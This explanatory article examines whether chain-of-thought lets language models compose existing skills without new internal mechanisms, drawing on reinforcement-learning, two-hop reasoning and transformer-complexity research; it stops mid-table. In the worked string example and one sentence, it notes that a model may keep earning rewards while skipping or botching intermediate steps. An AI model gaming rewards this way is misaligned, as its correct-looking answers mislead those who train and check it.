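# Chain-of-thought as composition in text: does combining known skills need a new mechanism in the weights?

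## What is the claim that models compose skills by writing intermediate steps?

A language model is a neural network that continues text by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Each run through the network's layers is called a forward pass. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model writes, so only the text changes from one pass to the next.

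Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give long addition as an example. A model can add two large numbers by doing many small additions and writing the results in its chain of thought, rather than producing the sum in one go.

This suggests a simple account of how models solve problems with several parts. A primitive, or atomic skill, is a single operation that the model can already carry out reliably, such as recalling one fact or reversing one string. Composition means using the output of one primitive as the input of another, as in g(f(x)). On this account, the model uses externalized composition. It applies f, writes down the result, reads it back and applies g, so the network doesn't need an internal mechanism to join f to g. In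 latent composition, the intermediate result exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes during a pass. The selection-only claim is that if a problem requires only externalized composition, reinforcement learning could produce new compositions just by changing which primitive the model uses at each step, without changing the primitives themselves.

### How the training works

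Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks the final result of each, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Usually nobody grades the intermediate steps. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for all the sampled answers to the same problem. It then raises the probability of the above-average answers and lowers that of the rest.

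Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler method. Researchers sample answers, discard the wrong ones, and train the model to imitate the rest. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that if a correct answer contains a bad step, RFT trains the model to imitate that step too. GRPO also uses the failed answers to the same problem, so it can make a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

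Studies often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a set of problems is the average over the set. A model with p = 0.01 almost always fails at pass@1, yet its pass@256 is about 92 percent. Large k therefore measures roughly whether a solution is within the model's reach at all, and small k whether the model produces it dependably.

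### A worked example with two functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small string functions for the composition experiments in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they do. Two of these functions are easy to compute by hand. Function A removes adjacent repeated characters, and function B wraps each character in « and ».

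Suppose that a model can apply A and can apply B, and that the problem asks for A and then B on "aabb". The following chain of thought is enough:

1. Apply A to "aabb". The second a repeats the first, and the second b repeats the first, so both go. Result: "ab".
2. Apply B to "ab". Result: «a»«b».
3. No function remains. Answer: «a»«b».

With B first and A second, the steps are:

1. Apply B to "aabb". Result: «a»«a»«b»«b».
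2. Apply A to «a»«a»«b»«b». Marks now separate the letters, so no character equals its neighbour. Result: «a»«a»«b»«b».
3. No function remains. Answer: «a»«a»«b»«b».

The model must choose a function at each step. In the first problem, it must choose A at step 1 and B at step 2. Its weights are the same at both steps, but it can choose differently because by step 2 the text includes a line with A's result. The selection rule is the mapping that the weights compute from the text so far to the primitive the model uses next. A single rule, such as "take the earliest function in the order that has no result yet", handles both problems.

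Having chosen B, the model must find B's input. Both "aabb" and "ab" are in the text by then, and B works on either, but only "ab" leads to the right answer. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, make this part of the job explicit. They draw a problem as a graph in which each node v is one use of a skill, and each arrow runs from a use that produces a result to a use that needs it. The input and output at a node are

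x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, earlier outputs that v needs), z_v = f(x_v)

where ℓ_v is information in the problem itself, ψ_v assembles the input, and f is the skill. A written solution is then an ordering of the nodes in which no skill comes before a result that it depends on. In the string example the graph is a chain and ψ just takes the latest result. Other problems branch and merge, and there the model has to fetch results from further back.

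Next the model applies the function. A step here is a step in the text, and applying one primitive can take many forward passes, because writing «a»«b» may take several tokens. Finally the model has to stop at the right moment. A model that answers "ab" has applied A correctly but stopped too soon. Yuan and colleagues sorted wrong answers into similar categories: ignoring the composition, ending early, misreading the nesting, and getting a single function wrong.

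In the B-then-A problem, B leaves nothing for A to remove from any string of letters, so a model that skips A during training still gets the right answer every time. Barzilai and colleagues raise the general worry that a model may keep earning rewards while relying on incorrect intermediate steps. On problems where the order matters, such as A then B on "aabb", skipping A at least produces a wrong answer.

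### Three premises

The selection-only claim bundles together three statements which could be true or false separately.

- The text premise: intermediate results pass from one primitive to the next as written tokens.
- The mechanism premise: each primitive runs on an in-weight mechanism that already existed before the reinforcement learning began. An in-weight mechanism is a computation that the trained parameters implement, for example through a group of attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) and feed-forward units (which transform it at one position).
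- The selection premise: training changes only the selection rule.

The selection premise doesn't follow from the mechanism premise. Training could make an existing mechanism more accurate without building a new one. Every primitive would then still run on existing mechanisms, but training would have changed something other than selection.

Barzilai and colleagues write the selection premise down as an equation. They model a language model's preferences for the next token, given text x, as

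f_θ(x) = Σ_j g_j(x) ⟨h_{s(x),j}, θ⟩

Each of the J fixed tasks outputs one candidate for the next token, and g_j(x) is the candidate from task j. The term in angle brackets sets how much that candidate counts at step s(x) of the chain of thought, and h is a fixed label for the pair of step and task. Training adjusts θ, which changes how much each candidate counts but not the candidates themselves. This selection rule is cruder than the one in the string example because the trained part depends on how many tokens the model has written, not on which tokens they are.

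Barzilai and colleagues assume this structure. They motivate it with earlier empirical work and the observation that fine-tuning at a small learning rate leaves a network's features roughly fixed. They describe the result as a "behavioral abstraction" of a language model. Their theorems can therefore show what follows if training only reselects, but they can't be evidence that it does.

The claim also depends on what counts as a mechanism. The weights compute the selection rule, so a change in the rule is a change in the weights. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, which operate on an intermediate result, from routing mechanisms, which determine what result goes where, and treats both as things a model has to learn. Suppose that reinforcement learning builds new circuitry for "use the latest result, not the original string". A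 defender of the selection-only claim can accept this, because the circuitry performs no operation on strings and serves every pair of functions alike. A critic can reply that a general ability to route results is the new mechanism at issue. The disagreement is partly about the word "mechanism", and the claim is clearest as a denial that composition needs new machinery for the primitives or new machinery dedicated to particular combinations of them.

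### What is possible and what happens

The claim that composition needs no new mechanism has two readings. On the possibility reading, some setting of the weights solves the composed problem by externalized composition, using the old primitives and a suitable selection rule. An explicit construction could establish this. On the descriptive reading, real training ends up at such a setting, so no new mechanism forms in practice. Establishing that requires measurements on trained models. For example, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) combined a base model with signals from its trained counterpart.

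The possibility reading can hold while the descriptive reading fails. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network to shorten strings by fixed rules, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". These two rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". After reinforcement learning, the network often combined rewrites like these into one step, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", which they call a macro. The rules did not require macros, so the possibility reading still holds for problems with enough room to write out every step. But answers were limited to 256 tokens, and on the harder problems even the shortest solution by single rules did not fit. The possibility reading therefore holds only when the model has space to write down the intermediate results.

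### What would count against each premise

We can test the text premise directly by editing the chain of thought. Suppose we change the written "ab" to "ba" after step 1 of the first worked solution and let the model continue. If B takes its input from the text, the answer should become «b»«a». If the model still answers «a»«b», it got the intermediate result from somewhere else. This could well happen, because the model can recompute the result from the problem, and later passes can also draw on activations at earlier positions, which may hold more than the visible tokens do. Correct answers without a written intermediate result would also count against the premise, as do macros, at least for the step they skip.

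A component that is missing before reinforcement learning but that the model depends on afterwards would be evidence against the mechanism premise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 candidates, internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. The paper treats them as behaviours that training constructed from scratch, but the scores alone don't seem enough to show this. A feature can score near zero because it doesn't exist yet, or because it exists but the model rarely uses it when reasoning. In the second case, the later rise in score would reflect a change in selection. Telling the two apart would require looking for the feature in the original model and testing whether it does the same job there when switched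 on.

The selection premise fails if training changes how well the model executes its primitives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that much of the improvement comes from this change. If a problem takes five steps, each independently correct with probability 0.3, the model solves it about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3^5). If each step is correct with probability 0.7, it succeeds about 17 percent of the time. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that more accurate execution can matter a lot, but weaker evidence that selection matters little, because each problem repeated one kind of operation and left the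 model few choices.

The same arithmetic shows why final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish errors in selecting a primitive from errors in executing it. If a model selects the right primitive with probability s and then executes it correctly with probability e, five steps succeed with probability (s × e)^5. Raising e from 0.3 to 0.7 with perfect selection improves accuracy exactly as much as raising s from 0.3 to 0.7 with perfect execution, so e has to be measured separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes doing this with a probe that gives the model the intermediate result and names the operation, which leaves nothing to select. Three small models scored close to 100 percent on two operations probed this way but solved no held-out combinations in 64 attempts per problem, so poor execution was clearly not the cause. The probe can also underestimate a model's ability to execute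 an operation. Some of Qu's models had seen one of the operations only inside combinations, and they failed it almost every time in isolation but used it correctly within some complete solutions.

### New capabilities or old ones

The premises bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches new capabilities or draws out existing ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Capability elicitation makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and capability creation enlarges the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every sequence of tokens, so almost nothing is strictly impossible for it.

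Whether an improvement looks like elicitation can depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Wang and colleagues treat the five-step problem, with a success rate of 0.24 percent, as effectively unsolvable for the model, and say that it yields no successes in 128 attempts. By their own formula, though, 128 attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 27 percent of the time. With a few thousand attempts, success would be nearly certain, and the later improvement would look like elicitation.

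These definitions concern a model's behaviour, while the selection-only claim concerns what happens inside the network. If training teaches a model to chain A and B when it practically never did so before, the capability is new by Li and Liu's standard even if every mechanism behind it is old. So reinforcement learning may create capabilities while changing only selection. Whether the selection-only claim is true affects what developers should invest in. If it is true, reinforcement learning will not add a primitive that the original model lacks, however long it runs, and developers have to supply that primitive by other means.

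In Qu's account, Yue and colleagues (2025) and Zhao and colleagues (2025) represent the view that reinforcement learning mostly reweights behaviour learned in pretraining. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, hold that training routes problems to known strategies and improves those strategies, and they saw no new ones emerge. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training mainly teaches a model when to use the reasoning mechanisms it already has. Yuan and colleagues argue that a learned composition is itself a new skill. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, agree that reinforcement learning can synthesize new strategies, but only in a model that has first mastered the separate skills. Wang and colleagues attribute the new capability to more accurate steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues disagree most with the view that training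 only selects among existing behaviours, because they hold that it builds new procedures out of weak ingredients. Qu argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of training depends on which primitives and complete solutions the model could already produce.

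## How does composing inside a single forward pass differ from composing in text?

The answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the name that joins the two facts, here Lennon, the bridge entity. A model that writes "The performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono" is composing in text. If it writes "Yoko" first, any composing happened in the activations of a single forward pass.

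### Two lookups in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that run in a fixed order. The network keeps a vector of activations for every position in the text, and in each layer the attention heads and then the feed-forward units update it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, work out what this structure implies for two-hop questions. They start from earlier evidence that a transformer stores a given fact mostly in the feed-forward units of a few neighbouring layers. For the question about *Imagine*, a successful pass would then go roughly like this:

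1. The lower layers combine "performer" and "Imagine".
2. The feed-forward units that store the first fact produce activations that stand for Lennon.
3. In a higher layer, attention carries those activations to the end of the question and combines them with "spouse".
4. Higher up again, the feed-forward units that store the second fact produce activations that stand for Yoko Ono.
5. The last layers turn these into a high probability for "Yoko".

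The second lookup needs the result of the first. Suppose the network stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10. By the time the pass retrieves Lennon, it is past layer 10 and can't go back. Adding more text to the question doesn't help, because a later position can use a result from layer 20 only in layer 21 or above. So the network has to be able to retrieve the second fact in a later layer than the first. The fixed number of layers also limits how many lookups can follow one another in a pass, and this limit has a formal counterpart in the theory of computation.

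Once the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer, as if a user had typed it. Layer 10 runs again, now with Lennon in its input, so it no longer matters which layer stores which fact. The model needs only the recall it would use for the plain question "Who was John Lennon's spouse?"

Two-hop questions are well suited to composition inside a single forward pass, because each hop only requires recalling one fact. The string functions of Yuan and colleagues are less suited to it, because if f alone needs several forward passes, g(f(x)) is unlikely to fit into one.

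### Ruling out shortcuts

A correct direct answer doesn't prove that the model combined anything. Plenty of web pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could link the song to her without first identifying Lennon. It could also guess, since "the United States" is right often enough to raise scores on questions about someone's country of birth. These shortcuts make latent composition look better than it is, and so make the written step look less necessary. Researchers can remove questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training data, but searching an entire pretraining corpus for such pairs is very hard.

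Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 693 triplets such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. No pretraining text connects this Russ with Showing, so a model that names the city has to connect the two through Hay. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

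For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the steps written out and once directly. These examples gave the models a chance to learn the general procedure. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 phrasings of every question, there were 68,580 training examples.

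All four models learned the single facts, and they reached good accuracy on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, all four stayed at chance. The researchers could compute answer probabilities for Llama and Qwen, and in both models the correct city was hardly more probable than a city taken at random from another test question.

This is good evidence for the mechanism premise, at least for factual recall. The models had learned the 243 test triplets only as separate facts but could chain them once the bridge entity was in the text, so they can't have needed a mechanism dedicated to those particular pairs of facts. But the training data included written solutions for other triplets, so the result doesn't show how much the weights had to change before the models would write steps in this way.

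The same models can compose latently under easier conditions. Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions without a chain of thought when both facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten distracting triplets. The same-document result is hard to interpret because training then makes Russ directly predictive of Showing, so the model may be using that association as a shortcut instead of composing the two facts.

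Balesni and colleagues had a clearer success when they paired an invented fact with a natural one, which the model had to know already. They taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked questions such as what year her favorite language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the models recalled the invented fact more than 99 percent of the time and the natural one about 65 percent of the time. They answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions directly, well above chance. A model can't compose with a fact it fails to recall, so the most they could have answered this way was about 65 percent, and they managed a little under a third of that.

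### Is layer order the real obstacle?

If facts being stored in the wrong order of layers fully explained the failures, direct accuracy should have been about 50 percent, because facts scattered evenly over the layers would fall in the right order half the time. Balesni and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since a network may store the same fact in more than one place.

They also tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. Llama 3 8B learned the first facts while only layers 0 to 12 could change, then the second facts while only layers 12 to 24 could change, and then the two-hop questions with every layer trainable. After two rounds of this, direct answers to the test questions were still close to chance. The experiment isn't conclusive, because training in stages damaged recall of the single facts, and the last stage could have moved facts between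 layers. In a second attempt, they added a training signal that pushed one layer to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The right order seems to be necessary but not enough. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is the form of the intermediate result. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input, and nothing forces the activations for these two roles to be similar. Composing in text avoids this problem because the next pass reads the same token that the last one produced.

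Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific version of this mismatch in a small 8-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The model saw all the single facts in training, but its two-hop training examples, which it had to answer directly, used only 95 percent of them (the "practised" facts). The researchers then tested it on new two-hop questions built from every combination of practised and unpractised facts. They repeated the experiment with a looped transformer, which runs through the same four layers twice in each pass.

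| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

In the standard model, success on a two-hop question depends on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn during training. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces what they do almost perfectly. For a two-hop question, the upper layers must use the bridge entity to look up the second fact, and the linear map fits much less well. The upper layers learn to do this lookup only for facts that appeared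 second in two-hop training examples.

In effect, a standard transformer has to learn a fact again in its higher layers before it can use that fact as the second step of a latent composition. This is the kind of new mechanism that, under the selection-only claim, composition in text does not need. Two interventions support this reading. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presenting them as activations and showing no two-hop questions, the failing cases improved substantially. Sharing weights between the layers also largely fixed the problem, because it made the facts in the lower layers available a second time. It also forced the internal form of the bridge entity to match the form that the lower layers normally receive, raising the similarity between the two from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means identical direction. On natural-language questions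 built from Wikidata, this looped model with shared weights reached 79 percent when only the second fact was unpractised and 66 percent when both were.

This may also explain why one natural fact was enough for Llama 3 8B. In those experiments, the invented fact always came first and the natural fact second. If pretraining had already trained the model to use facts about Scala as a second step, this case matches the second row of the table, while the fully invented triplets match the last row. If this explanation is right, the reverse order, a natural fact followed by an invented one, should fail. Balesni and colleagues didn't test that order.

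The evidence from larger pretrained models is more mixed. Biran and colleagues (2024) got better answers to multi-hop questions by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, as one would expect if the bridge entity often arrives too late. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found many cases that don't fit a sequence of lookups. They studied questions with two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. To interpret a set of activations, they copied it into a different prompt and had the model describe it in words. On average, for four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4, but the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only between layers 5 and 6. This inversion didn't occur with two hops and grew stronger as the number of hops increased.

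Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers recall many related entities at once and that attention in deeper layers then selects one. Their interventions suggest that this early recall influences the answer. But the questions concern real people and places, so the subject and the answer may well have appeared together in pretraining, and a direct association between them would also make the answer readable in early layers. The finding therefore gives reason to doubt that correct multi-hop answers usually come from a chain of lookups. It doesn't affect the constraint, which applies only when a lookup needs the result of the previous one. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found both two-hop circuits and shortcuts in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

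### Latent composition in the models of 2026

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro directly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly, in a test built on facts models had already learned. GPT-4 managed about 10 and 4 percent on the same questions. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Because a number links the facts, models are unlikely to have learned a direct association between the question and its answer, and giving the most common answer every time would score below 5 percent. Gemini's interface has no setting that turns reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

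Those scores also relied on filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46 percent of the two-hop questions and 18 percent of the three-hop questions. The filler adds positions at which the layers can work in parallel, but it contains no intermediate results and so feeds none back to the first layer. The extra positions evidently help, but every model was still at or near chance on four-hop questions. Models were also better at adding up several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain of equally many facts. Both results fit the idea that the limit is on depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another.

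By September 2026, the limit had moved again. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and put each at least 20 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30 percent of the time. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with descriptions that each added one more step. Astra scored 70 percent when it had to identify Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, 62 percent when it also had to identify the Danube from the city of Ulm, and 20 percent when it also had to identify Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol never scored above 4 percent on these longer versions.

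Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and Astra may have used associations to skip some steps, but the prompts were newly written and the difference between the models is large. One guess is that Astra loops through its layers. It could then retrieve facts from the early layers a second time, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and carry back far more information than a single written token holds. OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence instead, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls the claims about Astra's architecture rumours.

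Small models are poor at latent composition, even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of text. Each test prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. Given "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with "1987". Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent, and almost every model stayed within five points of that. The exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 percent but lost most of this advantage once 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

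The same models answered at least 99 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the person's birth year, so the difficulty came from the extra hop. The location of stored facts in the network can't explain this failure, because the models had no stored facts to retrieve. Ordinary pretraining at this scale seems to give models too little practice at using one retrieved item to find the next. These were base models, without any later training, and not all models fail this way. Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly when the prompt supplied tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem several times.

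Allen-Zhu also points out that latent and written composition can work together. A model that covers two hops per line instead of one could in principle cover twice as many hops in the same number of lines. This complicates the selection-only claim, because a line that covers two facts shows only one step in the text, but the network needed some way of joining the facts to produce it. Even if a strong model writes "John Lennon" before answering, it may have been able to reach Yoko Ono without writing the name, so the written name doesn't establish the text premise.

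### Training on written steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied what happens inside a network when it learns to write the bridge entity. They used an artificial world with as many entities and relations as that of Zhang and colleagues. As in that study, they trained an 8-layer transformer on every individual fact but left 5 percent of the facts out of the two-hop training examples. They trained one version of the model to give the final entity directly and another to write the bridge entity first.

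The direct version learned to answer new questions about practised facts, but only long after it had memorized its training examples. It never learned to combine the unpractised facts, even after millions of training steps. The version that wrote the bridge entity was almost perfect on new questions about practised facts within about 4,000 steps, and it also learned to combine the unpractised facts.

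Yao and colleagues studied a network whose input gives a starting entity followed by two relations. They read the activations at each layer as if they were the network's final output, and swapped in activations from altered inputs to see which ones the answer depended on. They found a circuit with two stages.

1. In the first stage, the lower layers look up the bridge entity from the starting entity and the first relation. The upper layers pass it on to the output, and the model writes it.
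2. In the second stage, the network reads the written bridge entity, ignores the starting entity and the first relation, and looks up the final entity from the bridge entity and the second relation.

When the model answered directly, the bridge entity appeared only at layer 5, leaving the last three layers for the second lookup. With written steps, the second lookup can use every layer, and a transformer with just two layers learned the task.

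Yao and colleagues describe the circuit as using the model's weights twice. They tested this by running the trained model's layers twice, with a blank token in place of the written bridge entity. The last layer still contained the correct final entity. The second lookup therefore depends more on another pass through the same layers than on the written word. Writing a token provides that pass, as does a looped architecture.

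Part of this supports the selection-only claim. The model saw the unpractised facts in training only as single facts, yet it could chain them in text, as could the fine-tuned models of Balesni and colleagues. What it learned from the two-hop examples therefore also applied to facts that those examples never used.

The order of entity and relation also suggests that learning to write steps changed more than the choice of the next primitive. In a single-fact question, the entity comes before the relation. In the second stage of a written solution, the relation is already in the question and the bridge entity comes after it. Because the order is reversed, the network can't just repeat its ordinary recall. It has to learn to fetch the right relation from further back and combine it with the entity it has just written. This is routing in Kong and colleagues' sense, and it is compatible with the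 selection-only claim.

The depth of the first lookup is harder to reconcile with the selection premise. When the model wrote its steps, the bridge entity was readable at layer 3 for practised facts but only at layer 5 for unpractised ones. If training on written steps had changed only the selection rule, there would be no obvious reason for the same kind of recall to happen at different depths. Repetition may be the cause, since each practised fact appeared as the first hop of about seven two-hop examples on average, in addition to its appearances as a single fact. But then repetition has changed how the network carries out the primitive, which contradicts that premise.

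The network started from random weights and learned the single facts and the written steps together, so the experiment can't show whether existing mechanisms survive new training. It also learned by imitating solutions the researchers supplied. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce the successful steps itself, and Yao and colleagues leave that case to future work. The quality of the steps probably matters there too, since solutions a model samples for itself can contain errors in the second step or in both. Their model tolerated second-step errors in up to about 20 percent of its training examples, but errors in both steps did much more damage.

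A more direct test would be to teach a network single facts first, then record the layer at which it recalls each one and the components that recall depends on. Researchers would then train the network to write steps using only some of the facts, and repeat the measurements on the rest. If the network still recalled those facts at the same layers, and removing the same components still disrupted recall, the written steps would be using the old mechanisms. If recall had moved, training the network to chain facts would have also rebuilt the mechanisms for recalling them.

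## What can a transformer compute with written steps that it cannot compute without them?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform in a single forward pass. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, makes this limit precise and measures how much each written token adds. The results are about expressivity, which is what an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting.

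### Depth and size

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate applies an operation such as AND, OR or NOT to input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. Similarly, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches (its size) but only 10 rounds (its depth), because the matches within a round can happen at the same time.

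A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how fast size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | Which problems belong to it |
|---|---|
| AC0 | Those that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can solve, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs |
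| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | Those that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth growing like log n and at most two inputs per gate |
| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory growing like log n |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| P/poly | Those that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve, even if the circuits for different n have nothing in common |

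Each class contains the ones above it, provided that, for each of the first three classes, one simple procedure generates the circuits for every n. TC0 includes sorting, multiplication and division.

Showing that one class is strictly larger than another is much harder. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, but whether TC0 equals P was still open in August 2026, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). No one had proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1 either, since that would also show that TC0 differs from P. Most specialists expect all these classes to differ, and many theorems about transformers assume that they do.

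Some of these assumptions may soon become theorems. In late November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) described AI proofs that had just settled other old questions in complexity theory, including an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. P ≠ NP itself remained unproved, though Aaronson thought a proof was not far off.

### Why a written token adds depth

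Theorists place a transformer among these classes by building a circuit that simulates it. They build a small circuit for each part of a layer, join these circuits, and stack the layers. Attention averages over up to n positions, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers doesn't depend on n, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. A transformer that answers in a single forward pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

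This result assumes log precision, meaning the number of bits in each activation grows like log n, just enough to represent a position in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a constant number of bits, the limit drops to AC0.

Writing a token and reading it back removes the limit on depth, because the intermediate result enters the next pass at the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. After 100 written tokens, a result may have gone through 100 passes in a row. This works only if the tokens depend on the computation. Li and colleagues use this requirement to explain an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

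Running parity shows the process in its simplest form. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model starts from 0 and goes through the string, writing 1 if the last result and the next input bit differ and 0 if they are the same. For the input 1011, it proceeds like this:

1. The last result is 0 and the input bit is 1. They differ, so write 1.
2. The last result is 1 and the input bit is 0. They differ, so write 1.
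3. The last result is 1 and the input bit is 1. They are the same, so write 0.
4. The last result is 0 and the input bit is 1. They differ, so write 1.

The written bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer, since 1011 has three ones. Every step applies the same operation to two bits, so a longer string needs more steps but no new operation.

Parity doesn't require written steps if the model has log precision, because TC0 circuits can count the ones all at once and check whether the total is odd. Li and colleagues found that even a one-layer transformer could learn to compute it directly. Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is harder. The yes-or-no version of this task, called the word problem for the group S5, is to decide whether n shuffles in a row leave every cup where it started. It is among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that a TC0 solution to it would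 give TC0 solutions to everything in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can solve it in a single forward pass for every n. With about n written steps, a transformer can solve it by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compose such shuffles, under three conditions. In the first, the model learned to give only the final answer. In the second, it also learned to output the intermediate arrangements at earlier positions, but never read them back. In the third, it wrote the arrangements and could read them. Only the third condition worked well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the rate for guessing among five options. The second condition gave the model the same intermediate answers to learn from, so the advantage of written steps here can't just be that they provide more training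 data.

### How much do more steps add?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written steps to the time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, where t may grow with n. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors in the last expression,

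TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given time and memory, respectively, and ⊆ means "is contained in". So a transformer with t written steps can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t steps, and no problem that would take a Turing machine more than about t² + n² steps. Combined with the bounds of Li and colleagues, this implies the following for transformers with log precision.

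| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Is it more than without steps? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | No |
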